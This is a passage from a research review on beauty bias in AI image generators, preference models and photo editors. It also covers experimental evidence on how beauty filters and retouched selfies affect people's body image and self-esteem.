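Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 runs of a contest between real photographs and AI-generated faces, scored with a rescaled Bradley–Terry formula. When they chose real faces that participants found less attractive (34 out of 100 on average) and AI faces that participants found more attractive (68), the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When they chose more attractive real faces (64) and less attractive AI faces (54), the real photographs led by only 12 points, or 52% of comparisons.

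The second contest doesn't exactly reverse the first, because the difference in attractiveness was 10 points instead of 34. Both match-ups are also artificial. They show that looks could distort a leaderboard, but not how much looks have distorted any existing one.

Researchers tested preference models by editing 40 labelled features one at a time in 100 portraits, which produced 16,000 images. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the models' scores.

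| Preference model | Correlation of score with "attractive" | Place among the 40 features | Another strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | "Chubby", −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | "Young", 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | "Chubby", −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | "Chubby", −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | "Narrow eyes", −0.39 |

For comparison, "attractive" wasn't among the five strongest features for either of two scoring models that had not been trained on human preferences. Many preference models are built from one of these, CLIP, so the bias probably comes from the human choices used to train them. ImageReward may have less of this bias because of how its developers collected those choices. Their raters described each picture and scored its quality before ranking, and the instructions stressed fidelity and a match with the prompt. But ImageReward also differs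 from the other preference models in other ways.

Editing one feature can accidentally change others, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on real photographs. It was the only one of the five models whose training data included such photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both photo collections. In one example, four preference models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, higher than an unattractive one from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, even though the Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises.

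### When the score overrides the request

Mannering and colleagues then used preference scores to steer several image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. A method called ReNO adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". Before adjustment, the faces from PixArt-α were unattractive, as the prompt requested, averaging 0.15 on an automated attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of adjustment with HPSv2.1, they averaged 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

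In a smaller run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Retraining two generators on preference scores, instead of adjusting the noise, increased the attractiveness of faces in both. In one of them, non-white faces often became white.

A user who asks for a plain, realistic portrait might therefore get a flattering one because the score outweighs the request. Preference tuning is common. In August 2026, LMArena's ranking of open-weight image generators, which anyone can download, included 18 models. Ten had documented preference tuning, three had none, and the documentation for the other five was inconclusive.

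One remedy is to ask raters about fidelity rather than taste, which seems to shrink the bias without removing it. Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores afterwards:

adjusted score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. The two β values are chosen to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(change in the scores)² + λ × (mutual information between A and the adjusted score)

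Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, and it is zero if a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score. The number λ sets how much the correction may change the scores to reach zero. The researchers fitted the β values on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four preference models and all five generators, no correlation remained above 0.11.

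The correction takes little compute, but it depends on a predictor that matched human judgments of whether a celebrity was attractive only 81% of the time. The correction also shouldn't apply when a user asks for an attractive face. The tests covered only the scores, so they can't show whether a generator tuned on corrected scores would draw people who look more ordinary.

### What generators draw when nobody mentions looks

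In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts asked for people such as a Nigerian female pharmacist or a German male cook and, apart from asking for a visible face, didn't mention appearance. They compared the 51,300 resulting faces with 89,435 photographs of real people. They scored all of the images with three automated measures, and 550 American adults rated 1,374 of them.

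The generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on the first automated measure, 0.94 on the second and 0.43 on the third. Human raters gave the photographs an average of 3.10 out of 7, and rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The raters saw only an oval crop of each face, without hair, clothes or background. On the first two automated measures, 23% of generated faces scored higher than the median professional fashion model, as did 37% of faces from prompts that asked for a woman.

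The size of the gap between generated faces and real photographs depends on which photographs are used. On the first measure, it was 1.98 against the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits, but only 0.06 against another research collection. The gap might also be smaller against the selfies people post, because they choose which ones to share.

For the companies with a clear sequence of releases, the automated measures suggest that the problem is fading. Human raters disagree.

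| Generator | Lead over photographs, automated (standard deviations) | Lead over photographs, human raters (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

The human figures come from few images, only 20 for Midjourney v7, so small differences between releases mean little. But Midjourney's lead fell by more than half on the automated measure while it rose in the human ratings. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may fail to capture what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces. Their main automated measure correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, just below the minimum of 0.50 they had set in advance. A company that checks its generator with such a measure could believe it had solved a problem that its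 users still see. The correction that Mannering and colleagues propose also relies on automated attractiveness scores, so the same doubt applies to it.

Beautification also varies a lot between generators. Human raters judged faces from Google's Nano Banana Pro only 0.37 points more attractive than the photographs. The audit can't show why generators vary, because releases differ in training data, filtering, design and preference tuning all at once.

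### Race and skin tone

If filters and generators pull faces towards a standard, it matters whose standard it is. *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) asks whether Instagram filters encode a white ideal of beauty. The audit by Alvero and colleagues provides a good deal of evidence on the same question for generators.

On all three automated measures, faces generated from prompts for Nigerian, Ethiopian and Black people ranked in the bottom three of 14 categories. White faces ranked first on one measure and Korean faces ranked first on another.

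Automated measures could favour white faces, so the researchers also ran them on real photographs. On the first measure, white people scored 0.23 higher than Black people in photographs and 0.61 higher in generated images. On the second, the gap was 0.38 in photographs and 0.74 in generated images. A constant bias in the measure would affect both kinds of picture equally, so the generators seem to add to the gap. However, the gap could also widen if a measure responds more strongly to the same improvement on a white face than on a Black one. After the researchers adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, weight, blur and 38 other features, 77% of the gap remained on the first measure and 99% on the second.

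Human raters found generated faces more attractive than photographs in all six broad ethnic groups. Black users who ask for a portrait may therefore also get a flattering one, but generators seem to improve white faces more, judging by the automated measures.

Some users describe themselves in words instead of uploading a photo. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, tested such prompts, which described features such as eye colour, hair and nose shape. Women and non-binary people who often used social media evaluated 1,200 of the resulting images. They rated 86.5% as showing lighter skin tones and 74% as showing younger people. Prompts with traits that people tend to see as ugly, such as a wide nose, produced more sexualised images.

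Describing a person's character in a prompt can also change the generated face. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) generated 13,200 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured the similarity between groups of images. Faces from prompts for "intelligent" or "trustworthy" people tended to resemble those from prompts for "attractive" people. The link was strongest for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for white people. A user who asks such a generator for an intelligent-looking portrait could therefore get a prettier one. However, the study covers only one older model, and its similarity measure could itself be biased.

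### Real people after generated ones

Attractive generated faces may also make real people look worse by comparison. In a second study, Alvero and colleagues had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone rated the same twelve applicants, whose profiles showed photographs of real people. Eight other profiles were mixed in, and these showed unaltered photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the group. The researchers had picked AI faces that earlier raters found very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real ones.

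People who saw the AI faces would have invited the twelve applicants to an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% among those who saw unaltered photographs. They also rated the applicants 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. All three differences were statistically significant, though those for interview invitations and hireability only just (p = 0.037 for each after correction for multiple tests). Retouched photographs had no such effect.

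Contrast is the obvious explanation, but the AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and ethnic mix. Suspicion might also have spread to the other applicants, since participants in the earlier rating study had correctly labelled these eight faces as AI-generated 79% of the time. But the applicants with AI faces got slightly higher trust ratings themselves. If each AI face added to the contrast, one might also expect the effect to grow as participants saw more of them, but it didn't.

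The retouching result doesn't show that beauty filters are harmless. The researchers copied the Facetune app's mild one-tap enhancement, which smooths and brightens skin without changing the shape of the face, whereas the filter that Gulati and colleagues tested changed the nose, eyes and chin.

### What editors do to a user's own photo

Mannering et al. and Alvero et al. studied strangers' faces, but someone who uploads a selfie to get a professional headshot cares whether the result still looks like them. Two studies of photo editors come close to addressing this question, although neither asked people to judge pictures of themselves.

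Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six AI editors photographs of celebrities and four written instructions in a row, such as to add a hat or turn the hair crimson. After each edit, face recognition software compared the result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, similarity over the four edits averaged 22–33% below the starting value. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a turned head is harder to recognise, and instructions to turn the head generally lowered similarity the most. But the editors also made an average of about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. For example, some turned hair brown when told only to cut it in a bob. Men, especially dark-skinned men, got more of these changes, as did older people in most cases.

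That study can't show whether editors beautify faces. Nair and colleagues deliberately left out edits to the nose, jaw and make-up. Their count of unrequested changes covered only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so an editor could have smoothed wrinkles without raising the count.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open-weight image editors changed skin tone in 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. The 20 prompts asked for roles or situations and never mentioned race or skin tone. One asked for the person to be shown as a senior executive in formal business attire, which is close to what a headshot customer wants. Two AI models rated the 5,040 results and found lighter skin than in the original in 62–71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The figure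 was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asians and 44% for white people. By the same ratings, apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

Human raters saw less lightening than the AI raters did. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the humans gave the three editors average scores of about 3.2, while the AI raters gave the same pictures about 3.5 to 3.6. But the humans confirmed that the change differed by race, so the evidence for a racial difference is stronger than the evidence for the headline percentages.

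Seo and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no retraining, which was to put a description of the person's skin tone, hair and features before the editing instruction. With one editor, this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The reported reductions look too large, though. They average 0.87 across the seven racial groups, which were about equal in size, but the editor's mean score before the fix was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so the mean could have fallen by at most 0.62. The fix also made the editors somewhat worse at carrying out the requested edit, and it leaves the extra work to the users whose faces the software gets wrong.

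The evidence that headshot tools make customers look younger or thinner is only indirect. Preference scores rise when a face gets younger or thinner, and generators steered by those scores produce younger people, but neither finding shows how often a headshot tool changes a customer in these ways. A direct test could give the tools recent, unedited photos, ask only for a new background, and have the customers' acquaintances compare the results with the person. The customers would be poor judges, since the experiments by Epley and Whitchurch suggest that many would mistake a slightly beautified version of their face for the real one.

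## What experiments find when people see a beautified version of themselves

Epley and Whitchurch found that people often mistake a slightly beautified portrait for their real face, so a mild filter may not affect their self-image much because they don't notice it. The woman with the narrowed nose does notice the change, and she could take the picture as a sign of how good she looks or as a reminder that her real nose is wider. Experimenters have tested both possibilities by showing people altered pictures of themselves and then asking how they feel about their looks.

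### One's own face as the standard

Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins set out in 1987, compares the actual self, meaning the qualities people believe they have, with the selves they measure it against. The ideal self has the qualities they would like to have, and the "ought" self has the qualities they feel obliged to have. Higgins argued that falling short of an ideal makes people sad and disappointed, whereas falling short of an obligation makes them anxious. Research on filters is mostly about the ideal, and some of it reduces the theory to a subtraction:

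gap = ideal attractiveness − actual attractiveness

People rate both their own looks and the looks they would like to have. Suppose the woman rates herself 6 out of 10 and would like to be an 8, a gap of 2. A filter might widen the gap to 3 by raising her ideal to 9 or by lowering her rating of her own face to 5. It might also narrow the gap, for instance if she sees the slimmer nose and decides she doesn't want it. A change in the gap alone doesn't show whether her ideal or her rating of her own face changed.

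A celebrity's face can also serve as an ideal, but people can explain away the difference because the celebrity was born with other features and employs a make-up artist. A picture built from their own features is harder to dismiss. People also seem to look at a likeness of themselves differently from a stranger's. In one experiment that Soman and colleagues describe, 60 people estimated the weight of lifelike virtual figures and were more accurate when the figure came from a scan of their own body.

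A filtered selfie doesn't necessarily do more harm than a celebrity's photo. *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021) explains that research on comparisons with better-looking people describes two opposite outcomes. One is contrast, in which people judge themselves more harshly beside the attractive image. The other is assimilation, in which they feel similar to the attractive person and rate themselves higher. Because a filtered selfie closely resembles the person in it, it could show them that they can look good, as a flattering haircut does. But the resemblance could also strengthen contrast, and we can't tell from theory which outcome filters produce.

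### A slimming filter, a video and a blue tint

*Digitally curated beauty*, a 2025 paper by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz, compared the effect of seeing one's own filtered face with that of seeing somebody else's. According to Dolan (2025), in *Social self-comparison*, the work began when Schroeder, of the University of Missouri, watched a TikTok video in which a woman used software to make herself look thinner. The woman called the result her ideal body and a motivation to lose weight. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz suspected that comparing oneself with such an image might be worse than comparing oneself with other people.

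The final sample was 187 American social media users recruited online, aged 19 to 66, of whom 156 were women and 153 were white. They answered questions about their body size and social media use before they were randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, 63 people applied a filter that slimmed their face. In the second, 79 watched a video of someone else using that filter. In the third, 45 applied a filter that only tinted their picture blue. The blue tint is a good control because the people who used it also spent time looking at their own face on a screen.

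Afterwards, participants reported how much they had compared themselves with what they saw. They also answered questions about "body dysmorphic" thoughts, such as whether they would be much happier if they could look just as they wished. These questions measure a style of thinking, and a high score isn't a diagnosis of body dysmorphic disorder. Participants also reported the gap between their current and ideal body size, their wish to lose weight, their attitudes to fat people, and whether they preferred the filtered image to their real appearance. To measure self-objectification, the habit of defining oneself by one's looks, they were asked how much traits such as weight mattered to them compared with traits such as energy.

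The people who had slimmed their own faces did worst. They had more dysmorphic thoughts, a larger gap between their current and ideal bodies, a stronger wish to lose weight, more self-objectification, more negative attitudes to fat people and a stronger preference for their filtered image. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, adds that watching someone else use the filter had weaker versions of some of these effects.

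The size of these effects is harder to judge. Reynolds reports that people who used beauty filters developed anti-fat attitudes that were 11% stronger, but a percentage change in a questionnaire score means little without the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, an 11% rise could be a move from 2.00 to 2.22. The groups had 63 and 45 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and will usually miss much smaller ones. When small experiments do find an effect, they also tend to overestimate it.

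The groups are also uneven, with 63, 79 and 45 participants. If each participant had the same chance of landing in each group, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a hundred tries. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz may have planned unequal groups, or lost more people from some groups than from others. They did exclude participants who used filters other than the one assigned, and such exclusions can undo some of the balance that randomisation creates. Soman and colleagues note that the paper neither describes how the randomisation worked nor reports whether the groups were alike at the start.

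The evidence that seeing one's own filtered face does more harm than seeing somebody else's is weaker than the evidence that the slimming filter is harmful. People who used the app handled their own picture, while the others watched a video, so the groups differed in what they did as well as in whose face they saw. They also answered different questions about comparison. People who saw their own face reported how much they compared themselves with their altered image, and those who watched the video reported how much they compared themselves with the other person, so a higher score in one group doesn't establish that the comparison was stronger. The design also partly explains the preference for the filtered image, because the only filtered picture that people in the control group had of themselves was blue.

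### Why mediation is weaker evidence

Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also wanted to explain how the filter did its harm. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Here the proposed step is comparison with one's filtered self. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

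The number a is how much the filter raises comparison, and b is how much more people in the same group want to lose weight for each extra point of comparison. The researchers assigned the filter at random, so a is an effect of the filter. But b is only a correlation, because they didn't randomly assign how much people compared themselves, and anything that makes people both compare more and want to be thinner will increase b.

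Suppose half of the people in each group are worriers, who score one point higher than the rest on both comparison and the wish to lose weight. The filter raises everyone's comparison by one point and separately raises their wish to lose weight by one point, perhaps by reminding them that thinness is fashionable. Comparison has no effect on anything in this example. But within each group, people who compare one point more also want to lose weight one point more, so b is 1. Since a is also 1, the indirect effect is 1, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the filter's whole effect to comparison. The plain difference between the groups would still be correct, because random assignment gives each group about the same share of worriers.

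The results of the mediation analysis are also inconsistent. According to the summary by Soman and colleagues, comparison accounted for part of the filter's effect on self-objectification, the wish to lose weight and anti-fat attitudes, but not for its effect on the gap between current and ideal body. This fits poorly with self-discrepancy theory, which predicts that comparing oneself with an ideal widens that gap. Dysmorphic thoughts mediated the effect on every outcome, mainly when the researchers compared the slimming filter with the blue tint. But someone who has such thoughts, for example that looking different would make them happier, will probably also say that they want to lose weight, so the measures of the supposed cause and the outcome partly overlap. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to compare themselves with the filtered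 picture and distract the others.

### Selfies with and without retouching

Looking at any picture of oneself may be unpleasant, even without a filter. Mills, Musto and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" harm*, tested this with 110 female psychology students at York University in Toronto, whose average age was 19. One group took a single headshot on an iPad and posted it to their Facebook or Instagram profile. Another group could take as many as they liked and retouch their favourite with an editing app before posting it. The control group read an article about travel and posted nothing. The women marked on a line how anxious, confident or attractive they felt, among other things, before the task and again about ten minutes later. The table gives the average change in points out of 100.

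| Change in | Untouched selfie | Retouched selfie | No selfie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling physically attractive | −6.5 | −6.0 | +1.9 |
| Confidence | −15.9 | −7.4 | −5.1 |
| Anxiety | +10.0 | +5.5 | −4.9 |
| Depression | +2.7 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Feeling fat | −0.2 | −1.9 | −6.3 |
| Satisfaction with body size | −1.4 | −0.8 | +3.1 |

Women in both selfie groups felt less attractive afterwards, compared with the control group (p = 0.02 for each). The women with untouched selfies also became more anxious and less confident than the control group. For the women who could retouch, the difference in anxiety was uncertain (p = 0.08), and there was no clear difference in confidence. The groups didn't differ reliably in depression, in feeling fat or in satisfaction with body size. Mills and colleagues point out that the photos showed only the head, so they may have had little influence on how women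 felt about their bodies.

Comparing the two selfie groups isolates the effect of retouching. Feelings of attractiveness fell by almost the same amount in both. Confidence fell by about half as much among the women who could retouch, although that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). If anything, retouching reduced the harm, so these results aren't evidence against it. Mills and colleagues had expected retouching to help and concluded that it mostly didn't.

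The finding of no difference in attractiveness is also imprecise. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two selfie groups runs from about 7 points in one direction to 8 in the other, while the whole effect of taking and posting a selfie was about 8 points. Retouching could therefore have made things considerably better or worse without this experiment detecting it.

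Posting a selfie may matter more than the picture itself. Mills and colleagues suggest that the women feared what others would think, and the women's emotions support this explanation. In Higgins's theory, falling short of an ideal leads to sadness, but these women became anxious, not depressed. The consent form may also have influenced the results. It warned everyone that they might have to post a selfie, so the control group's drop in anxiety may have been relief at learning that they didn't have to. That would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

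*Uploading your best self* (2020), by Marika Tiggemann and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 130 women aged 18 to 30 looked at Instagram pictures of either thin or average-sized women. The participants then took a selfie and had ten minutes to edit it. Afterwards they were in a worse mood and less satisfied with their faces, whichever pictures they had seen. Those who edited more had a larger rise in dissatisfaction.

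Everyone in this study edited a selfie, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of taking the picture or of answering the same questions for the third time. The researchers also didn't assign how much each woman edited, and women who disliked more about their faces may have edited more for that reason. In the randomized part of the experiment, thin images made women less satisfied with their looks, but those women spent no more time editing and changed their selfies no more than the others. This weakens that explanation a little, because passing dissatisfaction doesn't seem to drive people to edit, though long-standing dissatisfaction still might.

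### When the altered picture helps

Niu's experiment involved 205 women at a college in China, where beauty cameras are especially popular. Each saw a selfie from either a regular camera or a beauty camera, which applies a virtual makeover. The women with the beauty camera rated their appearance at that moment more favourably and were in a better mood. Within that group, women who saw a bigger improvement in the picture also felt better about their looks. They should have felt worse if the comparison effect had dominated.

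Niu also measured self-esteem indirectly, and the beauty camera didn't change that measure. The women may have enjoyed the picture without changing their underlying view of themselves, or they may have given the answers they thought were expected after using a flattering camera. But indirect measures are noisy, so the lack of change isn't strong evidence that their underlying view stayed the same.

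Niu didn't assign everyone in the beauty-camera group at random, which weakens the study. Niu compared the randomly assigned women in that group with the rest, but this could only reveal differences in what the study measured. The control condition may also affect the result. If an ordinary selfie makes women feel less attractive, as Mills and colleagues found, the beauty-camera group could do better than the control group just because the camera prevented that drop.

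Experiments suggest that the effect of seeing a beautified version of oneself depends on how one already sees oneself. *Augmented self* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments comparing regular mirrors with augmented-reality mirrors, which are screens that show shoppers their own face with virtual make-up. In one experiment, people who already thought well of their looks had a larger gap between their ideal and actual attractiveness after using the digital mirror, mainly because they rated their actual attractiveness lower. In another, people with lower self-esteem had a smaller gap because their ideal had come down. Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How AR Filters Impact People's Self-Image* that people with low self-esteem may feel better after using such a filter, while those with high self-esteem are more likely to feel worse. Ross (2025) found a similar pattern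 in a survey of 289 people, reported in *When Realities Clash*.

One guess is that someone who thinks she is close to her ideal has more to lose from seeing a better version of herself. Another is that someone who has always imagined that make-up would transform her may find that it only looks nice, and want it less. The two experiments found their effects in different groups, so neither simply repeats the other. The result for people with low self-esteem is compatible with Swann's view that flattery does little to change a poor self-image, since their ideal changed but their opinion of their own looks did not.

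Soman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people played collaborative games over video calls with friends or colleagues, sometimes with ordinary video and sometimes with a cartoon avatar that copied their movements. Their self-esteem was 1.05 standard deviations higher with the avatar, a very large effect that is probably an overestimate, given how few people took part. The software may also have contributed, since the avatar calls used FaceTime and the video calls used Zoom. Beautification is unlikely to be the reason, because 21 of the 32 said that the avatar depicted their actual self and only eight that it depicted their ideal. As with the selfies, the discomfort may come from having one's real face on display, which the avatar hid.

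### Stronger filters and uglier ones

Schroeder described the slimming filter as relatively subtle and said that more exaggerated filters might have larger effects. TikTok's Bold Glamour is an obvious candidate, but in 2025 John Toms and colleagues studied only how it changes faces. Petrova (2025) reports in *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* that the team photographed ten women with and without the filter and measured changes such as a 25% increase in the height of the upper lip. They didn't test how the women felt, so the study can't show whether the filter harms anyone's self-image.

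*Mirror, Mirror on My Phone* describes a study that did ask people about their own altered faces. Participants rated the personality, emotion, appeal and intelligence that their faces conveyed under different filters. They were judging pictures, though, and a person can think a filter makes them look clever without believing they are any cleverer.

Filters that make people uglier would be a useful control for beautifying filters, because they alter the face without flattering it. If self-esteem falls by the same amount with both kinds of filter, the likely cause is attention to one's own face rather than beautification. *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem* (Theuvenet) compared a "touch-up" filter with a "touch-down" one, but with only 11 participants, the study could have detected only a very large difference in their effects on self-esteem.

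### Portraits made from words

An AI self-portrait, a new image of the user made by a generative model, can be based on text instead of a photo. Guan (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, tested portraits made from people's written descriptions of themselves. The outcome was self-concept clarity, which is how clear, consistent and stable people find their beliefs about themselves.

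The participants were Chinese-speaking adults who had used generative AI in the past month. After exclusions, 328 remained in four groups:

- 80 people wrote 80 to 150 words about their character, values, interests or plans. ChatGPT turned the text into a picture, and they looked at it for a minute.
- 84 people did the same for a fictional person or another subject unrelated to themselves.
- 82 people looked at a ready-made AI picture for a minute.
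- 82 people described themselves but saw no picture.

Everyone filled in the same 12-item questionnaire before and right after the task, and Guan invited them to fill it in again 48 to 72 hours later. The table gives the self-portrait group's advantage in points on a seven-point scale, adjusted for differences at the start, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Self-portrait group compared with | Right after | 48 to 72 hours later |
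|---|---|---|
| Ready-made picture | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.38) | 0.23 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| Picture of something else | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.38) |
| Self-description without a picture | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.29) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.33) |

The effect is small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation in the main comparisons, but it hadn't faded after two or three days. The last row is the most informative because both groups had written about themselves and only one saw the resulting picture. Its intervals start at almost exactly zero (p = 0.047 right after and 0.054 at follow-up), so it's uncertain whether the picture contributed anything. Guan treats this comparison as exploratory and calls the picture's contribution modest. The estimate at follow-up is no smaller than the first one, so the data don't suggest that any contribution disappeared.

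Guan also tested whether the portrait works by getting people to reflect on themselves. Participants' answers about such reflection accounted for about half of the portrait's advantage over the two picture controls right after the task and about a fifth of it at follow-up. This analysis has the same weakness as Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's. Guan acknowledges that random assignment shows the task's effect on clarity but not whether that effect came through reflection.

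The experiment is therefore good evidence that a session of self-description and AI drawing makes people feel slightly surer of who they are. It isn't evidence about flattery, because Guan didn't vary how flattering the portraits were and none of them came from a photo of the person's face. People can also be very sure of an opinion of themselves that is wrong or makes them miserable.

### What the 2026 review found and missed

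This literature is thin. For a review published in October 2026, Soman and colleagues searched two databases for papers from January 2021 to May 2026 and found 517 distinct records. They read 61 in full and kept eight. They describe only one of these, Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's, as a randomised experiment, but in their quality assessment they also judge the digital mirror experiments by the standards for randomised trials.

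None of the eight studies measured positive body image, which includes appreciating one's body and accepting it as it is. Positive body image is only moderately related to body dissatisfaction, not simply its opposite. It also involves protective filtering, the ability to see an idealised picture without treating it as a standard. Experiments that don't measure positive body image can't identify the people whom a beauty filter doesn't bother, or explain why it doesn't. A newer experiment by Dietel and Vocks (2026) showed people beauty filters on their own and others' faces and included a body appreciation scale, but it didn't treat body appreciation as an outcome of seeing the filters.

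The review's rules excluded several relevant experiments. The two selfie studies appeared before 2021, Guan's experiment came out after the search, and Niu's is a dissertation, which the reviewers didn't accept. Niu's omission matters because it is the clearest case of a beauty filter raising people's opinion of their looks. *To beautify or uglify!* (Dijkslag, Block Santos and colleagues, 2024) is also missing from the eight, which is harder to explain because it is a journal article within the review's dates and subject. It examines the effects of face filters on body satisfaction, with self-esteem and self-identification as possible influences on those effects.

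The search terms may be the reason. The search only returned papers that mentioned a phrase such as "ideal self", "self-concept" or "self-discrepancy" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could easily have missed research on filters that doesn't use self-discrepancy theory. The reviewers' finding that self-discrepancy is the best-supported mechanism is therefore less impressive, since their search favoured papers that mention it.

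### Comparison, inflation or both

Four of these studies compared beautified images with ordinary images of similar participants, which is the best way to isolate the effect of beautification.

| Study | Beautified image | Ordinary image | Effect of the beautified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz | Slimming filter | Blue tint | Worse body image |
| Mills and colleagues | Retouched selfie | Untouched selfie | No difference in felt attractiveness |
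| Niu | Beauty camera | Regular camera | Higher opinion of own looks |
| *Augmented self* | Virtual make-up | Regular mirror | Depends on self-esteem |

The slimming filter result fits the comparison effect, and so does the result for people with high self-esteem who thought less of their faces after using the digital mirror. Niu's result points towards the inflation effect, although some of those women may have started out too hard on themselves. The result for people with low self-esteem in the mirror experiments fits neither effect, because they ended up wanting less rather than thinking more of themselves.

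The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked American adults mainly about weight and body size, while Niu asked Chinese students about their appearance in general. Timing could also explain the conflict. People might be pleased while they look at a flattering picture of themselves, then disappointed when they next see a mirror. An experiment could test this by asking the same people how they feel about their looks at both moments.

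Little is known about how long these effects last. Mills and colleagues measured people twice, about ten minutes apart, and Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz questioned people right after they had used the app. Guan contacted people again after two or three days, but asked about clarity rather than looks. Someone who uses a beauty filter every day for years might accumulate small harms, get used to the altered face, or forget each picture within an hour.

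## Filter use over time, cosmetic procedures and the direction of cause

People who often use beauty filters tend to be less happy with their looks than people who rarely do. That correlation alone doesn't show whether the filters cause the dissatisfaction.

Burnell, Kurup and Underwood (2021), in *Snapchat lenses and body image concerns*, surveyed college students and ran an experiment on lenses, Snapchat's name for its filters, many of which beautify the face. Students who took more photos with lenses had more concerns about their bodies. But in the experiment, the researchers found little sign that taking selfies with lenses changed how satisfied students were with their looks, compared with a control task unrelated to appearance. The correlation may therefore come largely from students who were already worried. Students who took more selfies without a lens before getting one good enough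 to post also had more concerns, which fits that explanation. However, an experiment with only one session can't detect a harm that builds up slowly.

### Anxiety and filter use six months apart

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart, about appearance anxiety, a persistent worry that one's looks fall short and that others will judge them badly. The women also rated how far they agreed with statements about their own behaviour, such as "I always use beauty or filter functions before posting selfies". Other questions covered searching for beauty advice and posting pictures to get likes and compliments.

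| Behaviour | Path from anxiety to later behaviour | Path from behaviour to later anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Using beauty filters | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Searching for beauty advice | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Seeking likes and comments | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If two women are equally anxious in the first survey but one scores a standard deviation higher on filter use, the model predicts that she will be 0.45 standard deviations more anxious than the other six months later, which is about half a point on the five-point anxiety scale. The paths only describe how anxious the women were relative to each other, so her own anxiety need not rise. Average anxiety in the sample fell from 3.38 to 3.10.

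### How a cross-lagged model works

Ma and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which fits two equations at once:

later anxiety = a × earlier anxiety + b × earlier filter use + error

later filter use = c × earlier filter use + d × earlier anxiety + error

The cross-lagged paths are b and d. Each equation includes the earlier level of the outcome because anxious women who use filters will probably still be anxious six months later, even if the filters do nothing. With standardised scores and no other variables, b depends on three correlations:

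b = (r(filter use 1, anxiety 2) − r(filter use 1, anxiety 1) × r(anxiety 1, anxiety 2)) / (1 − r(filter use 1, anxiety 1)²)

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two surveys. In this sample the correlations, in order of first appearance, are 0.57, 0.46 and 0.47, so b is (0.57 − 0.46 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.46²), or 0.45. The published figure, which adjusts for age, education and body mass index, is also 0.45.

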